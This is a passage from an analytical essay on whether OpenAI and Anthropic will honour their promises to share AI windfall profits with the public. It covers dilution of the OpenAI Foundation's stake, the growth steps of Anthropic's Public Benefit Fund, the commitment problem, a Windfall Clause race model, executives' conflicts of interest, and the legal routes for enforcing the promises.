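The Foundation's 26% stake will shrink as OpenAI issues new shares, because each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company. Investors call this dilution. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If the valuation includes the new money and all of it bought new shares, the new investors got about 14% of the company, and the Foundation's stake fell to about 22%.

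Before the investment, the Foundation's 26% of a $730 billion company was worth about $190 billion. Afterwards, its 22.3% of an $852 billion company was worth about the same. Selling shares at a fair price costs the Foundation nothing on the day, but it reduces the Foundation's share of any later growth. If the company reached $10 trillion, the stake would be worth $2.2 trillion instead of $2.6 trillion. Shares that OpenAI issues to its staff as pay also dilute the Foundation, but they bring in no cash.

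The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises tenfold over 15 years. That requires growth of about 16.6% a year, which is demanding but not absurd for a successful technology company. OpenAI called the extra stock "significant" but, as Transformer pointed out, has not said how many shares the warrant provides.

Outsiders can at least work out how big the warrant would have to be to make up for the loss of the cap. If it gave the Foundation one new share for every ten that exist, the Foundation's stake would rise from 26% to about 33%, or $3.3 trillion of a $10 trillion company. For the Foundation to reach the $9 trillion it would have received under the cap, OpenAI would need to issue it more than six new shares for every existing one, which would leave other shareholders with about 10% of the company. Microsoft is very unlikely to have agreed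 to a warrant that large.

The warrant also has the sort of threshold that the Windfall Clause avoids. At 9.9 times the starting price, the Foundation gets nothing extra, so other shareholders would do better if the price finished just below the threshold than just above it. A large, well-timed special dividend might keep the price below the threshold, unless the warrant adjusts for it.

### How far Anthropic's fund can grow

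Anthropic did not specify in its announcement whether the 50% price steps that let its board add to the Public Benefit Fund are equal or compound. If they are equal, a tenfold rise contains 18 steps, because the price gains nine times the baseline and 9 ÷ 0.5 = 18. The limit is then 5% + (18 × 2%) = 41%. If they compound, a tenfold rise contains only five steps, because five rises of 50% multiply the price by 7.6 and six multiply it by 11.4. The limit is then 5% + (5 × 2%) = 15%.

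Under Anthropic's registration filing, made eight days after the announcement, a step becomes available each time the share price rises 50% above "the prior share price milestone", starting from the public offering price (quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If*, 2026). The steps therefore compound, and 15% is the right figure. With an offering price of $83, the milestones are about $124.50, $187, $280, $420 and $630.

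The filing also rules out a step based on a brief spike, such as a few minutes of high prices on the first morning of trading. The closing price must have been above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and the average over the ten days before the new shares are issued must be above it too.

Even 15% is slightly too high, because the new shares increase the total. At each step, the board can issue new shares equal to 2% of those that already exist. After five steps, the company has about 10% more shares than it started with, and the fund has about 14% of them. The table assumes that the company starts with 18 billion shares and that neither it nor the fund sells any others.

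| Share price | Steps available | Fund's value if the board adds nothing | Fund's value if the board takes every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $41.50 | 0 | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $83 | 0 | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $249 | 2 | $211 billion | $392 billion |
| $830 | 5 | $703 billion | $2.3 trillion |

At $830 a share, about $1.6 trillion depends on whether the board chooses to act. The board may also add less than 2% at each step, because the rule says "up to". Anthropic has promised the left-hand amounts, if it pays them out at all, and has told people that the right-hand amounts are possible. O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested a similar variation on their clause, in which a firm would be obliged to create new shares for a nonprofit once the firm's profits or market value passed a certain level.

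The value of Anthropic's other giving also changes with the share price. TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match were together worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. Canelakes recalculated the total as about $144 billion at the price two trading days later, with the promises unchanged. At the offering price it would be $136 billion, and the founders' pledges would add the $112 billion that Pollard reported.

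For comparison, the 5% public stake that OpenAI discussed with the American government would have been worth about $43 billion at the company's June 2026 valuation, enough for a one-time payment of around $125 to each American.

### How a payment shrinks

All of these formulas assume that the profit is recorded where they count it and that the money reaches someone. A firm can pay less in several ways without breaking its promise, even if it doesn't intend to.

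**Reinvestment.** The firm in the earlier example earns $2.4 trillion and owes $251 billion under the Windfall Clause. If it spends an extra $1.3 trillion on research and rented computing, which count as costs in the year it buys them, its profit falls by 54% to $1.1 trillion, just below 1% of world output. Its payment falls by 96% to about $10 billion. Building its own data centres would reduce profit and the payment more slowly, because accountants spread the cost of a building over many years.

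In the 20% band, each dollar a firm spends cuts what it owes that year by 20 cents. That saving wouldn't justify wasting $1.3 trillion to avoid paying $241 billion, but it can justify a project that returns only 85 cents on the dollar, provided the return arrives in a year when the firm's profits have fallen into a lower band. AI firms have plenty of projects to choose from. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expected it to need more. He titled another section "There Will Be No Dividends". If that is right, Anthropic's fund will have no income from its shares and will have to sell some each time it gives money away.

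A firm that has promised to share its profits could reduce what it owes by licensing its technology cheaply to a sister company that made no such promise, so that the profit appears there. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed calculating the payment from consolidated accounts, which combine a company with its subsidiaries, and writing the contract to cover every affiliate.

No contract of that kind covers the suppliers. According to Zinner, five of the seven companies that bought Anthropic stock privately alongside its public offering already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. If computing stays scarce, much of the gain from Anthropic's models could end up as profit at Nvidia, Google or Broadcom, and Anthropic's promises do not apply to any of them. The public would then get less, though I would not call this evasion, since suppliers will always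 charge for something scarce.

AI firms can give away their own product. Fortune reported that Anthropic promised at least 400 host organisations a $10,000 grant each and free Claude credits as part of Claude Corps, its programme that places early-career workers at nonprofits. The grants come to at least $4 million of the $150 million Anthropic pledged to the programme. The credits are harder to value. Suppose a firm announces $100 million of credits at list price, serving them costs 40% of that, and the recipients use half. The gift costs the firm $20 million, and it may gain some future customers.

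The credits might still be very useful to a nonprofit that wanted them, but they are worth $100 million to it only if it would have spent that much cash on the same thing. Anthropic keeps its discounts for nonprofits and scientific institutions outside the fund because, it says, they also have commercial value. That is the honest way to count them. It has not said whether the fund could hand out Claude credits, or whether a charity could spend the fund's money on Claude. If a charity did, part of the gift would come back to Anthropic as revenue.

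Multiplying shares by today's price overstates what a large holder can raise. The fund has about 847 million shares. Anthropic sold 980 million in its public offering, the largest ever, and needed many banks to do it. Selling the fund's whole holding at once would push the price down and raise less than $70 billion. Selling a twentieth of it each year would be easier and would bring in about $3.5 billion a year at the offering price.

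Pledged money can take years to reach charities if it goes into a donor-advised fund, which has no payout deadline. In November 2026 Anthropic promised $50 million for nonprofits in the Bay Area, to cover the period up to the end of 2027, and chose to give it through a donor-advised fund that the San Francisco Foundation hosts. Canelakes reports that the first grants came to $500,000, or 1%. It is too early to criticize that pace, and this pledge at least has an end date.

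A donor who waits may give away more in the end, because invested money usually grows. But a grant made in 2045 comes too late to help a worker who loses a job in 2028.

Payout rates can also be used to check larger estimates. Pollard reported a May 2026 calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. At 5% a year, the usual minimum for American private foundations, that would require $740 billion of assets. Anthropic's various promises come to about $248 billion at the offering price, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake adds about $190 billion. Together they would have to pay out more than 8% a year to reach $37 billion. That is possible, but the estimate is of intended giving, and donors may not follow through.

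### What the money would buy after AGI

While asking investors for billions of dollars, OpenAI warned them that it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world" (quoted by Mowshowitz). It also suggested that they treat an investment as something close to a donation. The uncertainty about money is a serious concern, and it applies to the public's share as much as to the investors'.

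If AI and robots can make most things cheaply, the $30 a year from the Windfall Clause might buy what costs $300 today. But some things would stay scarce, including land, energy and raw materials, and people who own shares in AI companies would bid up their prices. Somebody with no wages and a small yearly payment could then be unable to afford rent, even if medicine were nearly free.

In a stranger case, having money no longer determines who gets what. A government might ration computing power, or whoever controls the most capable systems might choose who benefits. The value of a fund's shares would then depend on whether those in control were willing to honour them. Anthropic's fund holds Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them, so the fund would have no say in that choice. Access to the systems, or some control over them, might be worth more to the public than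 any amount of money.

Ordinary inflation or very fast growth would also affect the promises differently, depending on whether they are percentages or fixed sums. The Windfall Clause depends on profit relative to world output, and the Foundation's stake is a fraction of OpenAI's value, so both would adjust automatically. The $25 billion the Foundation has committed to spend is fixed, so it would buy a tenth as much if prices rose tenfold.

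OpenAI's old cap was also fixed in dollars, but the fixed sum went to the investors. If C is $1 trillion and V is $1.35 trillion, the nonprofit gets 26%. If every price in the economy then rises tenfold, V becomes $13.5 trillion, C is still $1 trillion, and the nonprofit gets 93%. Unless the caps rose with prices, the investors bore the risk of inflation and the public stood to gain from it. Under the new structure, both share that risk in proportion to their holdings.

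The uncertainty is also much easier for investors to bear. They chose the risk and how much to invest, and most of them have other assets. Someone whose main asset is the ability to work can't diversify in the same way, and would rely on the payment in the scenario where its value is hardest to predict.

This is an argument for paying some of the money early. If a fund sells shares in 2027, its managers know roughly what a dollar will buy, whether they spend it on vaccines, retraining or cash for people who have lost their jobs. But the fund gives up any later growth in those shares. If Anthropic's fund sold everything at $83 and the price later reached $830, it would have raised $70 billion from shares later worth $703 billion. Selling a fixed portion each year would avoid betting everything on either outcome, and the fund's published terms neither require nor prevent this.

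## Judging whether the firm would still want to pay

A firm can make a promise in good faith and regret it when payment is due. By then it has already had the benefits of promising, such as easier recruitment and friendlier press coverage, and paying will only cost it money. Economists call this the commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe if whoever makes it will later gain by breaking it.

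### The commitment problem

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner gladly promises to keep quiet. Both would be better off if the kidnapper could believe this, but once free, the prisoner would have no reason to stay silent. Schelling's solution was for the prisoner to confess to something shameful that the kidnapper could reveal. He also pointed out that companies have a legal "right" to be sued, which helps them borrow because few people would lend to a company they couldn't take to court.

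Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the problem can arise without bad faith. Suppose a government wants to keep people off a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. People build houses anyway because they expect the government to give in. Once the houses are there, protecting them is the sensible policy, so the government builds the dams. An AI firm's board could likewise promise a fifth of any windfall to the public in 2026, then decide in 2036, perhaps sincerely, that the money would do more good in its own safety research.

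Businesses guard against broken agreements partly by giving each other what Oliver Williamson called hostages in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A hostage is something valuable that a party loses if it breaks the agreement. Ideally it is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder, so that the holder isn't tempted to invent a breach. An AI firm could put shares in an outside trust that would keep them if the firm defaulted, though the trust would then have some motive to find a default.

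Giving up the power to break a promise can also be profitable. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that lenders distrusted England's Stuart kings, who sometimes didn't repay their loans. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled the Crown's finances and could stop it from defaulting at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. War with France also gave the Crown more reason to borrow, but lenders would not have lent so much if they had expected to lose their money.

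### When breaking the promise starts to pay

Suppose a firm earns a windfall W and owes a share s of it. If it breaks its promise, it expects to pay a penalty P and to lose goodwill worth G, from customers, staff and politicians. A firm that cares only about money will pay if

sW ≤ P + G

For example, a firm that promised 20% of its windfall might face an expected penalty of $30 billion for defaulting and lose goodwill worth $50 billion. Defaulting would then cost it $80 billion, which is what it would owe on a windfall of $400 billion. On any larger windfall, it would do better by keeping the money.

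| Windfall | Amount owed | Cost of default | Gain from default |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion | −$40 billion |
| $400 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | $80 billion | $120 billion |
| $5 trillion | $1 trillion | $80 billion | $920 billion |

The promise is safest when there is little money to share, which is the wrong way round for a promise about windfalls.

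A court that can order full payment makes default less attractive, because the cost of default then grows with the debt. If the firm thinks a court will do this with probability p, default becomes attractive only when W is above (P + G) ÷ (s × (1 − p)). With a 50% chance, the threshold doubles to $800 billion, and with a 90% chance, it reaches $4 trillion. If the firm is certain that a court would order full payment, no windfall is large enough to make default worthwhile.

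The court also has to be reasonably quick. Suppose it will certainly order full payment, but only after ten years and without interest. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the delayed payment costs the firm only 39% of what it owed, and the threshold falls to about $650 billion.

The firm may become less likely to lose in court as its windfall grows. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a firm with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful actors in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. One precaution they suggested was to give the recipients access to any AI that could help the firm in litigation.

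A firm that no longer wanted to pay would probably renegotiate rather than openly default. If it owes $200 billion and default would cost it $80 billion, it can offer $100 billion and present this as better for everyone. Recipients who doubt that they could collect the full amount may well accept. OpenAI replaced its profit cap before any payment under it came due, so it never missed one.

### Why an early promise costs so little

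If a firm sees a 1% chance of owing $200 billion in 15 years, its expected payment is $2 billion, which costs it about $0.5 billion today at a discount rate of 10% a year. If it instead sees a 20% chance of owing the same amount in five years, the same promise costs about $25 billion today, roughly 50 times as much.

A late promise is good evidence of intent only if the firm would find it expensive to break. The $25 billion that makes promises from 2026 seem much better evidence than those from 2018 is the cost to a firm that plans to pay. But a costly signal reveals intentions because an insincere party would find it too expensive, so the relevant cost is the one to a firm that plans to default. If defaulting would lose that firm $80 billion, its promise costs about $10 billion today. If defaulting would cost it only $1 billion of embarrassment, the promise costs about $0.1 billion.

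In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues thought that signing a Windfall Clause should count as evidence that a firm doesn't expect a windfall, because managers have a duty to shareholders not to give away likely profits. That inference doesn't fit companies worth around a trillion dollars. If their managers still make large promises, they either care about the public's share or expect something valuable in return.

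A firm also benefits from a promise as soon as it makes it, but pays later. Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund eight days before it filed publicly to sell shares, when public goodwill was more useful to it than usual. The timing means that Anthropic gained something from the promise, though it doesn't show that the promise was a marketing exercise.

Gifts that can't be taken back are stronger evidence. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has already moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds. He still votes those shares but no longer owns them. They were worth about $380 million at the offering price, or about 2% of his original holding. That is far less than the 80% he has pledged, but he has already given it up. The 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's fund have cost the company much less so far, because they belong to its wholly owned subsidiary.

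### Why rivals might want to sign together

Firms might also want a Windfall Clause for their own protection. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the clause to an earlier mathematical model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, each rival firm has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

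The winner's level of safety is the probability that the world avoids a disaster. Every firm gets 0 if there is a disaster, and a winner that avoids one gets 1. What the losers get depends on "enmity", which measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, losing to a rival that avoids a disaster is half as bad as a disaster, so the losers get 0.5.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

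Under the clause, the winner donates a fraction of the prize to good causes. Firms may not like those causes as much as they like having the money, so the model includes a "donation enmity", which measures how bad the donations are compared with a disaster. A pledge makes losing less painful, because the rival keeps less and some of the prize goes to causes that the loser partly values. If t is the pledged fraction and d is the donation enmity, the original enmity shrinks by this factor:

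(1 − t) ÷ (1 − td)

The table applies the model to the race above, with a donation enmity of 0.2.

| Fraction pledged | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65.2% | None | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | None | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader does best by pledging about 65%, the smallest fraction that removes the danger. It gives away most of the prize but still more than doubles its expected payoff, because without the pledge the race would probably end in disaster. A 5% pledge, the share Altman suggested each leading American developer give the government, barely affects the race.

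Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. A firm then joins if it expects to do better with everyone signed up than with no clause. In their main example, two firms don't yet know which of them is ahead. By their formula, the average chance of disaster without a clause is about 23%. Both firms would pledge the entire prize if their donation enmity was at most about 0.4.

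Firms become more willing to join as the race gets more dangerous, whether because there are more competitors, their capabilities are closer or they care more about losing. They are often even more willing once they know who is ahead. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can already win safely, since a clause would only cost it money.

The model is less useful for judging whether the winner would pay. Bova and colleagues show that firms rarely want to leave the clause during the race, and they call it a credible commitment for that reason, but they assume that the winner honours it afterwards. Once a firm has won and avoided disaster, it has already received the safety benefit. In the example, it would have 0.87 if it paid and 1 if it kept everything. If its rivals foresee this, the pledge won't reassure them during the race either, and the chance of disaster goes back to 60%.

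Bova and colleagues recognise that a winner might break its word, but reply that firms have so much to gain from a clause that they have a powerful reason to find a way to make it binding. That seems right, but Schelling's prisoner also had a powerful reason to make his promise binding, and the reason alone did not give him a way to do it.

They also assume that the race has a single winner, that safety always slows a firm down, and that a disaster hits every firm equally. If safer systems also sold better, firms would need less persuading to be careful, and the clause would be less useful to them.

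### Whether investors would go elsewhere

If only some firms sign, investors may prefer the others. Suppose investors value two rivals at $1 trillion each, half of it from possible windfalls. One then promises 20% of any windfall to the public, which lowers its value to $900 billion. To raise $90 billion, it has to sell 10% of itself, while its rival has to sell only 9%. O'Keefe and colleagues took this objection seriously because the more public-spirited firm might then lose the race.

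They replied that a firm could pay in equity. It could issue new preferred shares whose claim on windfall profits came ahead of the public's, so that new investors wouldn't bear the cost of the promise.

Paying in shares makes little difference by itself. If a $1 trillion company gives away $10 billion, its existing shareholders lose 1% whether it pays in cash or in new stock. The exemption is what protects new investors, but it also creates a loophole. A company with 100 shares when it signs could later issue 900 exempt ones, and the promise would then cover only a tenth of its profits. It could also sell exempt shares and use the money to buy back the original 100.

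An early gift of ordinary stock is simpler. The existing shareholders bear the cost, and later investors know how much of the company the public holds before they decide what to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic each raised more than $100 billion in 2026 after disclosing such holdings, so a public holding needn't deter investors, though both companies might have got slightly better terms without one. It is less clear how investors would react to a promise to give away a growing share of the largest profits, since those profits are much of what they are paying for.

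The model's rule that everyone must sign would remove the disadvantage, but it gives every competitor a veto, and new competitors keep appearing. Agreements between rivals can also attract antitrust scrutiny.

### Reasons to pay anyway

People who run companies want things other than money. Anthropic's seven co-founders may want to give most of their money away, and the default calculation doesn't rule that out. At the offering price, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, so one who gave away 80% would still have about $4 billion.

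Whether that makes giving easy depends on how quickly money loses its appeal. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. If so, giving up 80% of $20 billion hurts as much as giving up 80% of $200,000. Billionaires would find generosity easier than other people do only if the appeal of money faded faster than this. It probably does for money spent on houses and holidays. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, reported that Altman used to be very motivated by money but now has no more "stuff" he wants.

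Money also buys influence, and people may not tire of that so quickly. In the same interview, Altman was asked whether he did the job for power. He replied that this "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted interesting work and to leave a mark. An executive with those motives might gladly give up a personal fortune but still fight to keep the company in control of its money. The company's shareholders, many of them ordinary savers, also still have things they want to buy.

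A firm that breaks its promise may have to pay its employees more. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. That figure seems too large to rely on for AI researchers, whom several companies are bidding for, but some effect is plausible. About half of Anthropic's staff have joined its donation match, and they would presumably mind if the company dropped its own giving.

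But employees also own stock, which would be worth more if the company kept the money. And their influence may be weakest when the windfall comes, because a firm with AGI would need them less.

Fear of the government might work better, because a larger windfall gives the government more reason to act. If a firm earns trillions while many people lose their jobs, politicians will want to tax it heavily or take it over, so a firm that breaks its promise may not keep the money. Suppose breaking the promise raises the chance of losing half the windfall by 30 percentage points. The expected loss is then 15% of the windfall, and the threshold in the earlier example rises from $400 billion to $1.6 trillion. If it raises the chance by 40 percentage points, breaking the promise is never profitable.

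O'Keefe and colleagues found a precedent in the Belgian Congo. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made enormous profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb, and worried about criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

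A firm motivated by this kind of fear has most reason to share with those who can threaten it. An American company has good reason to keep the US government happy, but much less reason to worry about Malawi's. Sending a fifth of its windfall abroad might even make American voters angrier. And if advanced AI made a firm powerful enough to resist its own government, it would lose this motive to share.

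### Pressure to keep the money

A stock market listing gives a company many owners who never agreed to its ideals. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quoted Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thought the "real test" would come when public benefit became costly. The few public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are much smaller than Anthropic, so there is little precedent.

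The legal form does help a board that wants to resist. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. The price was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. Anthropic's directors can likewise justify a large gift, but they can also justify spending the money on research.

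Anthropic's founders control just over half the votes on general matters, so other shareholders can't easily overrule them. But the company will probably need to raise more money to meet its computing commitments, and it pays its staff partly in stock. A low share price makes both more expensive.

OpenAI hasn't yet faced this pressure. Grinstein (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*, reported its first formal step towards a listing in June, and Altman has since ruled out listing in 2026. Altman promised in the interview reported by Dina that the mission would come first even if the shares fell "a lot", and said he would accept slower revenue growth than the company could achieve. This is easier to promise before the shares are publicly traded, so the promise will be more credible if he repeats it after a bad quarter.

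Competition gives even a sincere firm a reason to delay paying. Money that goes to the public can't buy computing power, and a firm that believes it is the most responsible developer may conclude that spending the money on staying ahead is better for humanity. It could repeat that argument every year until the race is over. Kreps raised a similar worry about safety, asking whether companies would loosen their models' guardrails as Chinese competitors offered fewer restrictions.

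The people who made the promise may also have left. If there is a 10% chance each year that a new leader takes over, the original leader has about a 21% chance of still being in charge after 15 years. OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, and by January 2021 seven people had quit to found Anthropic. OpenAI's board fired its CEO, Sam Altman, in 2023 and soon rehired him. A successor would not be breaking their own word by abandoning an old promise, though they might still keep it out of principle or because breaking it would be expensive.

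### Executives with interests elsewhere

An executive can also benefit from a company's money before it becomes profit. If they own part of a supplier, they gain when their company pays that supplier more. Those higher payments reduce the company's profit and the amount available for the public.

The best-documented case is Altman's. He has no direct equity in OpenAI, but a document shown in court during Musk's lawsuit listed his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant. He also held $633 million of the payments company Stripe and $258 million of Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

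GeekWire reported, based on Altman's testimony, that he owns about a third of Helion. If OpenAI paid Helion $100 million more than the electricity was worth, Altman's stake would gain about $33 million, while the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about 22% of OpenAI, would lose about $22 million. There is no evidence that this has happened. Altman testified that OpenAI had never bought or received any power from Helion, and that a 2024 agreement only gave OpenAI the opportunity to do so later.

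But a deal can raise the value of a stake long before any electricity flows. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited press reports that he had proposed an OpenAI investment of about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. At that price, a one-third stake would be worth over $11 billion. The companies also discussed a power deal that would guarantee OpenAI 12.5% of Helion's future output, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*.

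In response, Altman told the court that he was "recused from it on both sides" when the companies made their 2024 agreement, and that he didn't sign it. He left Helion's board in March 2026 and said he would stay out of the negotiations. Helion also says that he recused himself from a potential deal between the two companies.

GeekWire reported that Altman defined recusal as covering "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That leaves out the beginning of a deal. By his own account, he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. Directors who know that their chief executive favours a supplier may be influenced even if he leaves the room for the vote.

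Altman took a larger part in OpenAI's $200 million data deal with Reddit in 2024, when he also had a large stake in Reddit. He testified that the deal arose from mediation under threat of legal action, that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it, and that the board would approve any final terms. These are reasonable precautions, but outsiders can't check how well they worked. After Altman returned in 2023, OpenAI's new board set up an audit committee to review such conflicts, but the House Oversight Committee complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the details.

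Some of the other examples are weaker. Musk's lawyer asked about a $10 billion computing deal with the chip maker Cerebras, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million, a tiny part of his wealth. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical scorecard, puts the contract at $20 billion and adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the director Adam D'Angelo also own Cerebras stock. It also objects that Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Several insiders with outside interests are a bigger problem than one, because they would have to police each other.

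Musk lost his case, so OpenAI avoided the remedies he wanted, including Altman's removal. But outsiders can't tell from the outcome whether OpenAI got a fair price in each deal.

Altman now regrets not taking stock in OpenAI. He said that having none had turned out to be a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people don't think about the world that way. Owning stock would give him a reason to object when the company overpaid a supplier, but also a reason to keep money from the public. OpenAI's president, Brockman, had a stake worth about $30 billion, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth 30b* (2026). That is about 3.5% of the company, so if OpenAI avoided a $200 billion payment, his shares would gain about $7 billion, while Altman would gain almost nothing directly.

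Anthropic's co-founders each own about 1.4% of their company, so the same $200 billion would be worth about $2.8 billion to each of them. But if they give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, each would keep only about $560 million. Founders who intend to honour their personal pledges therefore have much less to gain from breaking the company's promise.

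## Finding out who can change or enforce the promise

A firm that has decided to keep the money will pay only if someone can beat it in court or replace the people who made the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies based in San Francisco, so the relevant law is mostly Delaware's and California's. An outsider might try contract law, public benefit corporation law or charity law. Each has its own rule about who may sue, and almost nobody outside the companies qualifies under any of them.

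### Contract law

American courts enforce bargains, in which each side gives something up, but they don't usually enforce promises of gifts. If a company promises a hospital $10 million and then changes its mind, the hospital probably has no claim unless it relied on the promise, for example by starting to build a new wing. Some states are stricter about pledges to charity. In 1974 Iowa's Supreme Court made the telephone company Northwestern Bell honour a $15,000 pledge to a new college without requiring proof that the college had relied on it.

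That case had a named recipient and a definite sum. When a firm promises to benefit humanity, it is hard to say who could sue. An outsider can sue to enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give that person a right to the benefit, and a court is very unlikely to find that a firm meant to give eight billion people that right.

The Windfall Clause avoids this problem because the firm would sign with a distributor, which could sue in its own name. The distributor would have to show that a binding agreement existed, that profits had reached a level that required payment and that the firm hadn't paid. It could win the full debt, usually with interest. A laid-off worker or a farmer in Malawi still couldn't sue the firm, so they would depend on the distributor to be honest and brave enough to sue. The clause would also have to be a bargain rather than a gift, which several firms could arrange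 by making their promises in exchange for one another's.

The firm's shareholders might object that its directors had no right to sign the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American directors may sign it because it costs little in expectation and could improve relations with employees, customers and governments. Delaware companies have an express power to make charitable gifts, and Delaware courts ask whether a gift is reasonable. In a 1969 case, *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson*, the court used the tax limit on deductible corporate gifts, now 10% of taxable income, as a guide. Under the clause's rates, a firm would owe more than 10% of its profit once it earned about $2.3 trillion a year, so the guide would be less reassuring for the largest payments.

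A court would judge the directors' decision by the circumstances when they signed, though that helps them less now that a windfall looks more likely. Directors of public benefit corporations have somewhat more room because they may openly weigh the public's interest. Once a valid contract exists, a later board can't escape it by citing its duty to shareholders.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not signed anything like this for the public. The founders' pledges are explicitly non-binding, and no outside party has a right to the money in Anthropic's fund. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, but only to recover losses on their shares, and a company's shares may well rise if it breaks a promise to give money away.

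### Public benefit corporation law

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance three things, which Anthropic listed on the first page of its prospectus: its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose. A translator who loses her job to Claude would seem to be materially affected, so the directors should consider her interests. But under the Delaware statute they owe her no duty, and only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement.

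In an unlisted company, the stockholders who sue must also own at least 2% of the stock between them. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Going public therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue. Two percent of the company was worth about $30 billion at the offering price, while $2 million bought about 22,500 shares at the $88.91 close that Zinner reported for November 20. A charity, a union pension fund or one wealthy individual could now qualify. OpenAI is still unlisted, so its stockholders would need the full 2%, which was worth about $17 billion at its valuation in June.

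Winning would be much harder, because a board satisfies the duty if its decision is informed, disinterested, and one that some person of sound judgment would approve. Directors who spent the whole windfall on safety research would easily pass this test, and so would directors who spent it on data centres and explained that cheaper AI helps everyone. Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest under this test. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

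A successful plaintiff could get an order blocking a decision or making the board decide again. Damages are less useful because in most suits against directors the money goes to the company, which loses nothing by giving the public too little. The legal form mainly protects directors who want to be generous from shareholders who object.

### Charity law

The state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf if the people running a charity divert its assets or neglect its purpose. The attorney general can ask a court to order the return of the assets, block a transaction or remove directors. Members of the public generally can't bring these cases themselves, even when the charity exists to help them. In California they can ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, but the attorney general may refuse.

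The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so these powers cover its stock and its control of the business. They don't cover Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, an LLC owned by a business, or shares that a founder hasn't yet given to a charity. An attorney general would also find it easier to stop a charity from selling an asset too cheaply than to make it spend faster. If the Foundation took 20 years to spend its first $25 billion, its directors could say they were being careful, and a judge might agree.

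#### What OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its 2025 restructuring, which gave them a good deal of bargaining power. Rob Bonta of California set out his conditions in a memorandum of understanding with the company, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued parallel ones in a statement of no objection.

The California agreement lets the Foundation appoint and remove every director of the business, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also order changes to safety procedures or halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. Delaware's conditions require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. OpenAI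 must also give Jennings's office advance notice of significant governance changes.

The conditions mostly cover control and safety. They don't set a minimum that the Foundation must give away each year, set a deadline for the $25 billion, or require a majority of the Foundation's directors to be independent of the business. The officials who negotiated the conditions are the ones who can enforce them, so if they or their successors lose interest, members of the public have no obvious way to enforce them instead.

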